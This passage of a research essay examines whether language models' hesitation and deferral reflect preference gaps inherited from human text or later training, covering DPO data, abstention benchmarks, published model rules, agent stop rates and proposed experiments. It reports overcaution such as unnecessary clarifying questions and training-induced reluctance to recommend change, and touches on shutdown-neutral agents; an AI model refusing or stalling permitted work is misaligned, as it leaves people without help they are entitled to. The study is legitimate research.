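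Training on examples had no clear effect on whether the model asked questions where human supporters did. As DPO went on, agreement with people fell, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifications. The effect on how often the model asked is less clear:

| Version | Messages with follow-ups | Messages with clarifications |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.87% | 3.05% |
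| Mistral after training on examples | 20.03% | 0.47% |
| Mistral after DPO | 15.99% | 0.93% |

Follow-ups fell, as expected, but each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the ranges overlap. Clarifications rose, if anything, but both rates are so low that the difference could easily be due to chance. In the formula, a fall from 20.03% to 15.99% requires a penalty of only 0.27β. The fall in deferral from 20% to 3% in the worked example above requires a penalty of 2β, more than seven times as large.

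Preference data could train models to ask fewer questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. These figures include rhetorical questions and offers such as "Would you like more detail?", so they don't show how often the model asked for information it needed.

Shaikh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a set of Llama models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. They measured three behaviours together: follow-ups, clarifications and brief acknowledgements such as "I see". After DPO, the models used these 12.1% less often on average, and their agreement with people about when to use them fell by 42.5%. After PPO, an older method that uses a separate reward model, the falls were 7.0% and 39.0%.

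Prompting can make a model ask more questions without making it ask them when people would. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where appropriate, the share of its messages with follow-ups rose from about 11% to 42%, well above the human rate. The share with clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.16%, but their timing agreed with that of human supporters slightly less than chance would predict.

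As a sign of incomparability, when a model asks questions matters more than how often it asks. A person who can't compare two careers asks about considerations that might settle the choice, but has no reason to ask when one career is clearly better. If training makes a model's questions depend less on the situation, they become a worse sign of whether it can rank the options, even if it asks just as many.

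All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current assistants have had much more training, some of which rewards questions or caution. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparisons on a 2026 model or run them on dilemmas without a correct answer. Researchers could easily test such dilemmas on open models that come in both base and assistant versions, by giving both versions the same choices between careers, gifts or cities and counting how often each declines to choose.

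### Training that rewards guessing

Lambert describes a newer stage of training, added to the one based on human preferences, in which developers reward a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" earns nothing, while a random guess among four options averages 0.25. A model should therefore always guess, however unsure it is.

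A penalty for mistakes changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *c* points and abstaining still earns 0. A model that is correct with probability *p* gains on average by answering only if

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, which means *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks encourage models to guess because they use right-or-wrong grading. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions, so that the model knows how confident it has to be to answer. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is more than 75% likely.

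*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that a model should not answer outright because they have no known answer, leave out essential information, rest on a false premise or are subjective. In these tests, reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering, made models worse at abstaining by 24% on average. The effect appeared even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common.

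This kind of training can't directly penalise indecision between law and music, because there is no correct answer for a program to check. It could discourage indecision indirectly if a model trained to end every problem with a definite answer does the same with dilemmas. The subjective questions in *AbstentionBench* come closest to this case, but the benchmark's average combines them with questions about missing facts, where a model should abstain for a different reason. A model could become worse at noticing that a mathematics problem omits a number and still recognise that a career choice depends on the person.

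Right-or-wrong grading and human feedback also discourage different kinds of hedging. A program that checks only the number gives "the answer is 12, though I'm not certain" the same score as "the answer is 12", but a model that declines to give a number loses the point. Human raters may mark down the hedged answer for its wording. Reasoning training could therefore make refusals to choose rarer without reducing hedged language, while preference training could reduce hedged language without making refusals rarer.

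### What happens to the choice itself

Making hesitant answers rarer doesn't by itself give a model a preference between the options. Suppose the starting model recommends law on 40% of attempts, recommends music on 40%, and defers on 20%. If both recommendations have the same score and deferral scores 1 point lower, with β at 0.5, the trained model recommends each career about 48% of the time and defers about 3% of the time. It now almost always recommends a career, but it still recommends each equally often, so on Thornley's choice-based definition it still lacks a preference between them.

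Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, which makes this outcome plausible. But the two recommendations rarely get identical scores, and forced labels can create a false difference between them, as in the earlier example, where the improved law response scored 0.66 points higher than the music response.

With that difference included, the trained model recommends law 78% of the time and music 21%, and defers about 1% of the time. The penalty on deferral removed most of the hesitant answers, and the false difference in scores made the model favour law. A higher score for deferral would bring back the hesitant answers, but the remaining recommendations would still favour law by nearly four to one.

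## How later training puts caution and questions back

Preference training can remove hesitation from an assistant, but developers also train assistants to ask questions and hold back, mostly for practical reasons. An agent that deletes the wrong files does more damage than a chatbot that gives a poor answer, and asking first can prevent that mistake. When a current assistant asks a question or declines to choose, the behaviour may therefore come much more from its developer's training choices than from undecided people in the training text.

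### Written rules about asking and taking sides

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. The rules for conversation in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) favour answering. If it is unclear what the user wants, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. To avoid trivial questions, it should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want.

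OpenAI wants the model to be more cautious when it acts on the user's behalf, for example by sending emails or spending money. In one of its examples, a user wants to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the model offers to show the user the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

The model in this example compares the time a question takes with the expected time lost to a mistake. Suppose it is 95% sure what the user wants deleted, and a mistake would take two hours to repair. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes, so a question that takes the user one minute is worth asking. If the model archives the emails instead and a mistake takes five minutes to undo, the expected loss is 15 seconds, and it should go ahead without asking. The calculation doesn't depend on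 whether the model can rank its options. Like the robot in Benavoli and colleagues' game, the model asks because it isn't sure what the human wants.

OpenAI doesn't want constant questions either. It warns that users who have to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of approving everything. It also gives its rules different levels of authority. According to the headings listed in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a February 2025 version made the rules on asking clarifying questions and expressing uncertainty only "guidelines", which the context can override implicitly. The rule on taking an objective point of view was stronger, and a user or developer had to override it explicitly. The same model might therefore ask fewer questions in an app that seems to call for quick answers, even if the options it can compare haven't changed.

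The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes an example similar to the lawyer-clarinettist's problem. When someone wants help comparing job offers, the model may rely on priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, instead of asking what matters most or answering that it depends, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

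Other examples in the new version show how precisely OpenAI wants to control when the model asks questions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later wants a chocolate fondant, the model should ask whether they mean to make an exception. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should place the order without asking.

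On personal decisions, OpenAI wants the model to help people think without deciding for them. The new version of its Model Spec, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency by "substituting its own judgment". The model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. If someone asks whether to pursue law or music, a model that follows this advice might describe what they would give up for each career and leave the choice open. The reply would look undecided even if the model would reliably pick law when forced to choose. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. A choice between two good careers is surely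 a difficult case.

The rules also require neutrality on contested questions. In another of the new examples, a user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The approved answer gives the supporters' and critics' views without saying who is right. Infobae reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer such a request from a guess about what the person would like to hear. A model's refusal to take sides on such a question is therefore poor evidence that the two positions are incomparable for it.

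In the 2025 version, OpenAI approves of a hedge even when the model knows the answer. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should reply that some people believe in her and some don't. The user may be a parent with a child listening, and the hedge protects the child's belief.

One rule in that version comes closer to real incomparability. When two of the highest-level principles conflict, the model "should default to inaction". Most of these principles are prohibitions, such as the rule against helping to cause serious harm. Suppose an action would satisfy one principle and violate another. Improving the action slightly on the first principle doesn't remove the conflict, so the model should still do nothing. An observer who applied the small-improvement test could find a preferential gap that came from a single sentence written by the developer.

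Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, and describes it in *Claude's new constitution* as a crucial part of the process whose content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. An older list of principles from Anthropic (2023) shows how a written rule can become a preference label. One principle is to choose the response that asks the user for more clarification if unsure. A judge who followed it would choose the clarifying question in comparisons where the raters described earlier might have preferred a direct answer.

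These documents describe what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules, using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Both models are old now, and an average over many rules doesn't show how well a model follows the rules on asking questions and hedging.

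### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Developers who want useful questions have to reward them, but ordinary comparison labels are badly suited to this. A rater usually sees only the assistant's next message, and may prefer a guess at what the user meant to a question that doesn't yet provide an answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why assistants so often guess, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*.

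Suppose five people ask "Who won the cup last year?" Three of them mean football and two mean hockey. The assistant can name the football winner or ask which sport they mean. If we judge only the assistant's first reply, naming the football winner satisfies three people and asking satisfies nobody. But after one more exchange, asking could satisfy all five.

Let *p* be the share of users satisfied by the direct answer, *q* the share satisfied after a question and a reply, and *c* the cost of the extra exchange, measured in the same units. The question is better if

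*q* − *c* > *p*

In the example, *p* is 0.6 and *q* could be 1. If *c* is 0.1, the question is worth 0.9 and the direct answer 0.6. A rater who gives a response credit only for the information already in it treats *q* as 0, and so scores the question below any direct answer that satisfies someone. A careful rater could try to imagine the rest of the conversation, but would have to guess the user's reply and how well the model would use it.

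Zhang and colleagues instead simulate the rest of the conversation:

1. They start with a search query that people have answered in different ways, often because they read it differently. Each answer becomes a simulated user who wants that answer.
2. The model being trained writes six candidate clarifying questions, and another model writes a direct answer.
3. A third model plays each user and replies to each question, knowing which answer that user wants.
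4. A separate answering model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
5. Each question or direct answer receives a score equal to the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
6. The researchers turn the scores into pairwise labels. If a question and the direct answer have the same score, the direct answer wins.

DPO, the method described in the previous section, then trains the model on these labels. The tie rule is meant to prevent needless questions. If the assistant asks about the cup and still satisfies only the three football fans, the direct answer wins because it gets the same result in one message.

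The researchers tested the method on small models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families. They measured success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the expected answers that it gave.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of direct answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Examples of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
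| Questions, then DPO with an ordinary reward model's labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Questions, then DPO with labels based on the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single messages, but it substantially improved only Llama 2. Judging the final answer improved all three models by at least five points over training on example questions. However, every model in the last three rows always asked a question, and the labels only determined which question it learned to prefer. The result suggests that ratings of single messages are bad at identifying useful questions, but it doesn't show that they make models stop asking.

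Another version of the models could either ask a question or answer, and preference training made them ask much more often. Llama 2 asked in 12% of cases after training on examples alone and in 56% after DPO. The share rose from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma.

The rise from 12% to 56% in the Llama 2 averages corresponds to a score advantage of about 2.2β for asking, using the formula from the previous section. That is slightly larger than the 2β penalty on deferral in that section's worked example. Shaikh and colleagues used the same DPO method with ordinary labels, and their model became worse at asking when people would. Preference training can push a model towards deciding or towards asking, depending on which the labels reward.

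### Questions in the wrong places

Training that rewards clarifying questions can also lead a model to ask unnecessary ones. The Llama 2 model that could ask or answer agreed with human labels of whether a query was ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random with the same overall share of questions. These figures and the number of ambiguous queries in the test imply that the model asked about roughly 58% of the ambiguous queries and 53% of the unambiguous ones.

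This is less surprising given that Zhang and colleagues rewarded questions for leading to correct answers, whether or not the query was ambiguous. They found that asking improved answers to unambiguous queries too. The simulated users may have contributed to this by giving hints, since they knew the answer they wanted. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. A real user who asks for a fact usually doesn't know it and can't give the same help. The model may have learned to ask when it lacked knowledge, which has little to do with being torn between options.

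The model's timing was better on a broader measure, based on whether it answers directly when the query is unambiguous and its direct answer would be correct. Its decisions were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices. Zhang and colleagues also point out that asking about an ambiguous query is useless if the model can't use the reply. A question's timing may therefore suit the model even if it looks wrong to someone checking for ambiguity.

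Caution about actions could spread in a similar way. If a developer trains a model on many examples of checking before it deletes files or makes payments, the model might learn a general reluctance to recommend change. When a lawyer asks whether to leave their job for a career in music, such a model may suggest staying or waiting a year. This could look like human hesitation over a hard choice, but it would be a side effect of training meant to protect people's files. Comparing the model with its base version would help show whether the reluctance predates that training.

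### What this training does for someone who is torn

This kind of training rewards the model for asking questions that reveal what the user already wants. But a person who has a preferential gap between law and music has no preference between them for a question to reveal. If the model asks whether security matters more to them than playing music every day, they may not be able to say.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models, a simulated user who had no suitable reply to a question declined to answer it, and the researchers counted the final answer as wrong. If a developer scored career advice the same way, a question and a recommendation would both get 0 for a user torn between careers, because there was no particular answer that user wanted. The tie would go to the recommendation, so the model would learn to choose for people who had no preference and to question those who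 had one they hadn't mentioned.

The method also limited the models to asking one question or giving one answer, which rules out responses that would suit the torn user better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may sometimes be better to give several answers, as in "law for the money, music if you would miss playing", or to give none. They leave for later work the case where a model asks more questions after the user's first reply.

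In related work, Andukuri and colleagues used simulated users with different personas to train models to ask questions about open-ended tasks. They filtered out low-quality questions and trained the model on the rest. Open-ended tasks resemble career choices more than trivia questions do, but if each persona has settled tastes, the model still learns to discover preferences that already exist. To train a model for torn users, a developer would need some simulated users whose preferences had gaps, and a way to score conversations that didn't depend on reaching one correct answer.

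### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Data from agents at work give some idea of how often models still ask questions after this training. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

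The study also sorted the reasons why Claude stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer the user a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

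Most of these reasons have nothing to do with incomparable options. In a third of the stops, Claude needed test results, diagnostic information or access, and in another 11% it asked for permission. The largest category, in which Claude offers a choice between approaches, looks more likely to involve incomparable options. Suppose a web page loads slowly, and Claude offers either to store copies of its data or to rewrite the database query. Storing copies is quicker to set up but may leave the page showing old data, while rewriting the query takes longer but fixes the underlying problem. Claude might be unable to rank these options, but it might also prefer the rewrite and leave the decision to the website's owner, or not know how much stale data the owner would tolerate.

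Anthropic notes that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent plans before it changes anything, may also influence how often Claude stops. It cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude itself assigned the reasons in the table, and privacy constraints prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check them. Nearly all the sessions involved software, where a user can often test both approaches, so the rates may not apply to career or medical decisions.

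Anthropic states in the study that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. So at least part of this behaviour has a source other than human text. The study doesn't include a version of Claude without this training, so it can't show how large that part is.

### Tracing a question to its source

Training a model to ask questions makes each question weaker evidence of a preferential gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent faces 100 choices and has no preference in 20 of them. It asks the user about 60% of those 20 and 5% of the other 80. That makes 12 questions where it has no preference and 4 where it has one, so 75% of its questions come from a missing preference.

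Now suppose the agent's developer trains it to check what users want, and it starts asking in 40% of the cases where it has a preference of its own. It asks 32 questions in those cases and still asks 12 in the cases where it has no preference. The share of questions that come from a missing preference drops to 12 out of 44, or 27%, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

The wording of a hedge or question is no better as a guide to its source, because developers build on what a model has already learned from people. *Claude's constitution* says that Anthropic describes Claude in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text Claude learned from. If a developer trains a model to be wise, the model may hesitate as wise people do in books. The later training would then have caused the hesitation,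 while human writing supplied its form. A question can have both sources, so it may not be possible to attribute it to only one.

Comparing stages of training can still help show where an assistant's questions come from. If a base model, given the conversation as a dialogue to continue, asks questions at the same points as the finished assistant, later training wasn't needed to produce them. If only the finished assistant asks them, later training at least led it to do so, though the base model may already have been able to write them. Neither result shows whether the model could rank the options.

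## How to tell an inherited preference gap from copied wording

A model that declines to choose between a law career and a musical one may have no preference between them. Or it may be writing what people tend to write at that point, while having a complete ranking of everything it could do, with deferring first. Counting deferrals can't distinguish these cases, because any single deferral fits such a ranking. A set of choices from several menus can rule out a complete ranking, provided that every menu includes the option to defer.

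### Three menus

As before, let A be the law career, A+ the same career with a $1,000 raise, and B the musical career. D is deferring. Suppose a model reliably makes these choices:

| Menu | Choice | What a fixed ranking would require |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+, D | A+ | A+ above D |
| A, B, D | D | D above A and B |
| A+, B, D | D | D above A+ and B |

No fixed ranking of the four options fits, because A+ would have to be both above and below D. A tie between A+ and D could produce the same choices by chance, but making deferral slightly more or less attractive would break the tie and change one of those choices.

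The contradiction comes from the top and bottom rows alone. The menu with A and B tests for a chooser that ranks all the careers and defers whenever the best two are tied. If A+ and B were tied, this chooser would defer between them but take B over A, since A is worse than A+. If A and B were tied, it would defer between them but take A+ over B. It would never defer on both menus, so a model that defers on both is not just deferring on ties.

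Gerasimou compares his models of deferral in a similar way, by treating deferral as an option that is always available. Unlike someone with a complete ranking and a minimum standard, someone with incomplete preferences then contradicts themselves, because they rank the law career above deferring when it is the only career on offer and below deferring when the musical career is also available. Gerasimou prefers to treat deferral as choosing nothing, which removes the contradiction. He thinks that whether such a person is irrational overall is partly a philosophical question. On either treatment, no single ranking that includes deferral explains their choices.

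### When waiting is worth more on some menus

The three-menu argument assumes that deferring has the same value on every menu, which is false if the model expects to learn something. Suppose the model has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. It thinks there is a 50% chance that law is worth 10 and music 6, and a 50% chance of the reverse, so each career is worth 8 on average. If waiting reveals the truth but takes 1 off the value of either career, the model will get the better career and end up with 9, so it should wait.

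With a raise worth 0.2, the law job is worth 8.2 on average and waiting is worth 9.1, so the model should still wait. But when the menu has A and A+, A+ is better by 0.2 whatever the truth is, so the model has nothing to find out and should take A+ at once. These choices match the ones in the table.

To test this explanation, a researcher can charge for waiting and make sure it brings no information. In the example, waiting is then worth 8.2 minus the charge, so a model with a complete ranking should commit immediately.

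Removing the information matters because economists have sometimes treated the wish to postpone as indecision in itself, yet even the chooser in the example would pay to postpone. The dissertation *Towards a positive economic theory of indecisiveness* assumes that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if they strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either one, and links this to uncertainty about one's own tastes. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, concluded from the postponement experiment described earlier that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

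An observer can also miss a real preference gap. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* models someone who keeps their options open whenever they are in doubt. An observer sees a complete ranking of menus that reflects a preference for flexibility, even though the person's preferences among the options are incomplete. A language model that consistently chooses to wait could therefore have a gap too.

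People can learn about their tastes just by thinking while they wait, and an experimenter can't stop them. A researcher has more control over a language model and can give the deferred menu to a fresh run of the same model, with the same limit on reasoning and no notes from the earlier run. If the prompt explains this, the model has no reason to expect the later choice to be better informed.

The charge is a less symmetrical test, because a model that keeps deferring gives clearer evidence than one that stops. If a model pays to defer when it can learn nothing by waiting, that is hard to reconcile with a complete ranking of the options. If it stops deferring, it may have had a complete ranking all along, or it may have a gap in its preferences and avoid the charge by picking arbitrarily. Many people in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment likewise randomised only when it was free.

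A penalty also has to affect the model's choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to choose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. Extra words to alphabetize might therefore work as a penalty, at least for a model already shown to avoid them.

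Limited computation is another possible cause of deferral. All three menus have the same number of options, but law and music may take longer to compare than two versions of the same job. In Gerasimou's model of overload, complexity can be the time a decision requires, and someone who defers on one menu also defers on any larger menu that contains it. We can therefore test for overload by adding a career that is better than both A+ and B in every respect. A model with a preference gap between A+ and B should take the new career, while an overloaded one should still defer. But Gerasimou acknowledges that an overloaded person might in practice choose an outstanding option, so taking the new career would not rule out overload.

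### A rule that responds to wording

A model could also have learned to defer whenever a text describes a trade-off. People often write "on the one hand" before they admit that they can't decide, and an assistant's developer may have trained it to leave such choices to the user. This rule also produces the three-menu pattern, because only the menus with law and music contain a trade-off. The model might even keep deferring when doing so carries a penalty and provides no information, since the rule depends only on whether the text describes a trade-off.

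A researcher can test for copied wording by rephrasing the options while keeping the trade-off. For example, they can replace "law pays better, but music would make you happier" with a table that lists a salary and a satisfaction score for each career. If the model defers on the sentence but not on the table, the wording caused the deferral. The reverse test keeps the language of a trade-off but removes the trade-off itself, as in "On the one hand, law pays better. On the other hand, it would also make you happier." If the model still defers, it is responding to phrases such as "on the one hand."

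Translation is a more extreme form of rewording. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) gave OpenAI's models choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. GPT-3.5 chose the larger reward 37.2% of the time in Malay and 6.6% in Russian, and GPT-4's rates were 29% and 4.9%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step roughly doubled its average rate, from 16% to 34.5%. These models are old and the study concerned patience, but it shows how much the presentation of a trade-off can change a model's choices. A researcher who used only one language and one prompt could easily mistake such an effect for a preference or a preference gap.

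A model might also follow a subtler rule and defer whenever it sees a trade-off, however the text describes it. We can test for this by making the trade-off increasingly lopsided. In *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, Feldman and Zhou (2022) designed a study in which people work through lists of choices between lotteries and can defer some of them, which shows the range over which each person is unsure. With careers, we could raise the salary for law by $1,000, then $10,000, then $100,000. A model with a preference gap should defer over some range and then choose law, unless no salary is enough for it. A model that defers on every trade-off will still defer at a salary of ten million dollars.

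Suppose a model keeps deferring however the question is reworded, but stops once one option is clearly better. This could still be a learned rule, but the rule would depend on how the options compare. If a preferential gap is defined by choices, it is hard to say what more it would require.

### Random choice and arbitrary choice

Inconsistent choices, like deferral, are a possible sign of a missing preference. A model that has to pick may pick differently each time, which by Thornley's definition means it lacks a preference.

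Researchers have used this criterion to train artificial agents. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, Carissa Cullen and colleagues want to train the kind of agent that Thornley proposed, with no preference between runs of different lengths. They measure how randomly an agent chooses among the available lengths:

Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l* | π) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l* | π)

Here π is the agent's way of choosing, *L* is the length of the run, and the sum covers every available length *l*. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it splits 90/10, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds (simple simulated mazes) with a reward that encourages them to vary the length. The agents came close to the maximum neutrality score and still pursued their goals effectively.

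These agents choose randomly because of the reward, not because their values conflict. A language model's random picks may likewise come from something other than an inherited preference gap. People's random choices may also have other causes. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky choice again, and that researchers often read this as evidence against stable, complete preferences. But Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, whose work Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, found people who would pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. Some of them may just like randomising. In a later study, Agranov and Ortoleva said they could not distinguish incomplete preferences from complete ones that violate the Independence condition.

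How often a language model picks an option depends partly on its "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters its output. A model that gives law a probability of 51% and music 49% will pick law every time at a temperature of zero, but will split almost evenly at a temperature of one. Researchers should therefore measure the probabilities directly. They should also swap the order of the options, because a model that always picks the first one would otherwise seem to have a firm preference.

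*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) uses a different criterion, which Petersen calls arbitrary choice. He distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit, what they require, and what the agent actually picks. The agent lacks a preference between options if its preferences permit any of them and require none. If one of those options improves and the agent's preferences still permit the same options, the agent has a preferential gap.

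Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. If it went to the hay every time, it would prefer hay on Thornley's definition but could still lack a preference on Petersen's.

John Wentworth, a critic of incomplete preferences as a route to shutdown, objected in the comments that the agent's behaviour is what matters for shutdown. Petersen replied that preferences are "famously underdetermined by limited choice behaviour". An agent's choices may show a preference, a preference gap, or neither. Someone who takes A when B is available may prefer A, be indifferent, or be unable to compare them. When outcomes are uncertain, the choice also depends on the person's beliefs, so the choice alone isn't enough to infer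 the preference. The reason for the choice matters for prediction, because someone who took A arbitrarily may take B next time.

Wentworth's test of an agent's preferences can resolve some of these cases. He asks whether the agent would spend resources to move from one outcome to the other. If we put the mule beside the water and it walks a few metres to the hay, it prefers the hay. If it stays with whichever it is next to, it has shown no preference, though it might just be lazy. We can check for laziness by offering a slightly better bale a few metres from the first. A mule that walks to the better bale but won't walk between the water and either bale has a preference gap.

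*Why Not Subagents?* illustrates the general condition with pizza. If someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them, no utility function can represent their preferences. The paper calls this "strong incompleteness" and claims that a utility function can represent preferences with weaker gaps. If so, a weaker gap would produce the same behaviour as indifference, and no experiment of this kind could detect it.

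### An experiment on a base model and its assistant

A researcher could combine these tests in one experiment on an open model with base and assistant versions. The options should be tasks that the model will carry out, not careers for a user, because developers often train assistants to leave personal decisions to the user. For example, A could be alphabetizing 40 words, A+ alphabetizing 35, and B writing a 300-word story. The experiment needs many such pairs, perhaps 100, because the model will clearly prefer one task in some of them. Some pairs should be unusual enough that the model is unlikely to have read about anyone choosing between the two tasks.

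A base model continues text, so the researcher can write a log in which a worker records a choice after each of several menus, and have the model complete the last entry. The earlier entries should include both picks and deferrals but no trade-offs, so that they show the format without suggesting when to defer. For a fair comparison, the assistant receives the same log. It then receives the same menus as ordinary requests.

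1. **Menus.** Each version chooses from {A, A+, D}, {A, B, D} and {A+, B, D}, with the options in every order. Each menu appears in a separate conversation. Otherwise, an agent that follows Thornley's policy against money pumps may avoid A because it gave up A+ earlier, which would look like a preference for B.
2. **Information.** In half of the trials, waiting reveals a sample of each task. In the other half, a fresh run makes the later choice and learns nothing.
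3. **Price.** Deferring is free, or adds two or ten words to sort before the main task.
4. **Wording.** The menus appear as contrasting sentences, as tables and in a second language. Decoys use contrasting sentences although one task is better in every respect.
5. **Improvements.** The number of words to sort falls in steps from 40 to one, to find where deferral stops.
6. **Forced picks and swaps.** The researcher removes D and records the probability of each pick. In other trials, the model starts with one task and can pay two words to swap it.
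7. **Words alone.** The model answers the same question when nothing depends on the answer.

For the last step, *Mind the Gap* (2026) provides a format that lets a model choose either action in a dilemma or answer "Equal" or "Depends", which also covers "cannot decide". The paper excludes both neutral answers when ranking a model's preferences and reports their frequency separately. Here, researchers would analyze the neutral answers, and they should separate "it depends" from "I can't decide" because only the first suggests that more information would help.

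The forced picks should be compared with those expected from a model that has a complete ranking but chooses noisily. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if such a model splits evenly between A and B, it should pick A+ over B as often as it picks A+ over A. If the tested model splits evenly between A and B and nearly always picks A+ over A, but picks A+ over B only about half the time, that would indicate a preference gap. A base model could also produce this pattern by imitating two groups of writers with opposite preferences, so some logs should include the worker's earlier choice between the same tasks to test whether the model repeats it.

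In the table below, "the full pattern" means that the model makes the three-menu choices under every wording, when deferring carries a penalty and provides no information, and that it stops deferring once the improvement is large enough.

| Base model | Assistant | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Full pattern | Full pattern | The gap was there before assistant training and survived it |
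| Full pattern | Seldom defers, but its forced picks stay split after the improvement | Training removed the deferral and left the gap |
| Full pattern | Seldom defers, and its forced picks fit a ranking | Training gave the assistant a preference |
| Forced picks fit a ranking | Full pattern | Later training created the gap |
| Defers only on contrasting sentences, including decoys | Same | Both copy wording |
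| Defers only when waiting brings information | Same | Both wait to learn which task is better |
| Says it can't decide, but its picks fit a ranking | Same | Both copy the words without the gap |

Some results would fit none of these rows. A base model may ignore the extra work that deferring requires because nothing in its training gave it a reason to avoid work. It will then keep deferring however much work is added, which would be weak evidence of a gap. It may also fail to follow the log. The menu with A and A+ provides a check. If the base model doesn't pick the shorter version of the same task, we can't infer much from its other choices. If a model always picks B over both A and A+ but won't do extra work to swap A for B, it may have a gap and a habit of picking B, or a preference too weak to justify two extra words. Petersen's third possibility applies here, and the researcher should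 leave the pair unclassified.

Finding the full pattern in both versions still would not show that the gap came from people. To test that, the researcher needs people to choose from the same menus. Suppose people usually defer on 30 of the 100 pairs and the base model also defers on 30. If the two sets were unrelated, we would expect them to share about nine pairs. An overlap of 25, including many of the unusual pairs, would be good evidence that the model had learned which options people can't compare.

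The base model could have learned this and still be predicting what the worker in the log would do, without having a preference gap of its own. The researcher can check by adding a statement that the worker hates sorting and loves stories. If the base model then picks the story every time, it is following the description, and its earlier deferrals were predictions about the worker. The researcher should give the assistant the same menus without describing a worker, because the test concerns the assistant's own choices.

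## What current models do when options cannot be ranked

No published study seems to combine all the tests for a preferential gap, but several recent ones run parts of them. Some examine what models choose for themselves, while others give a model someone else's incomplete preferences and test whether it detects that they leave a question open. Most of the models had already been trained as assistants, so the results show more about how models behave after training than about where the behaviour came from.

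### Decisive answers to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could reply only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers.

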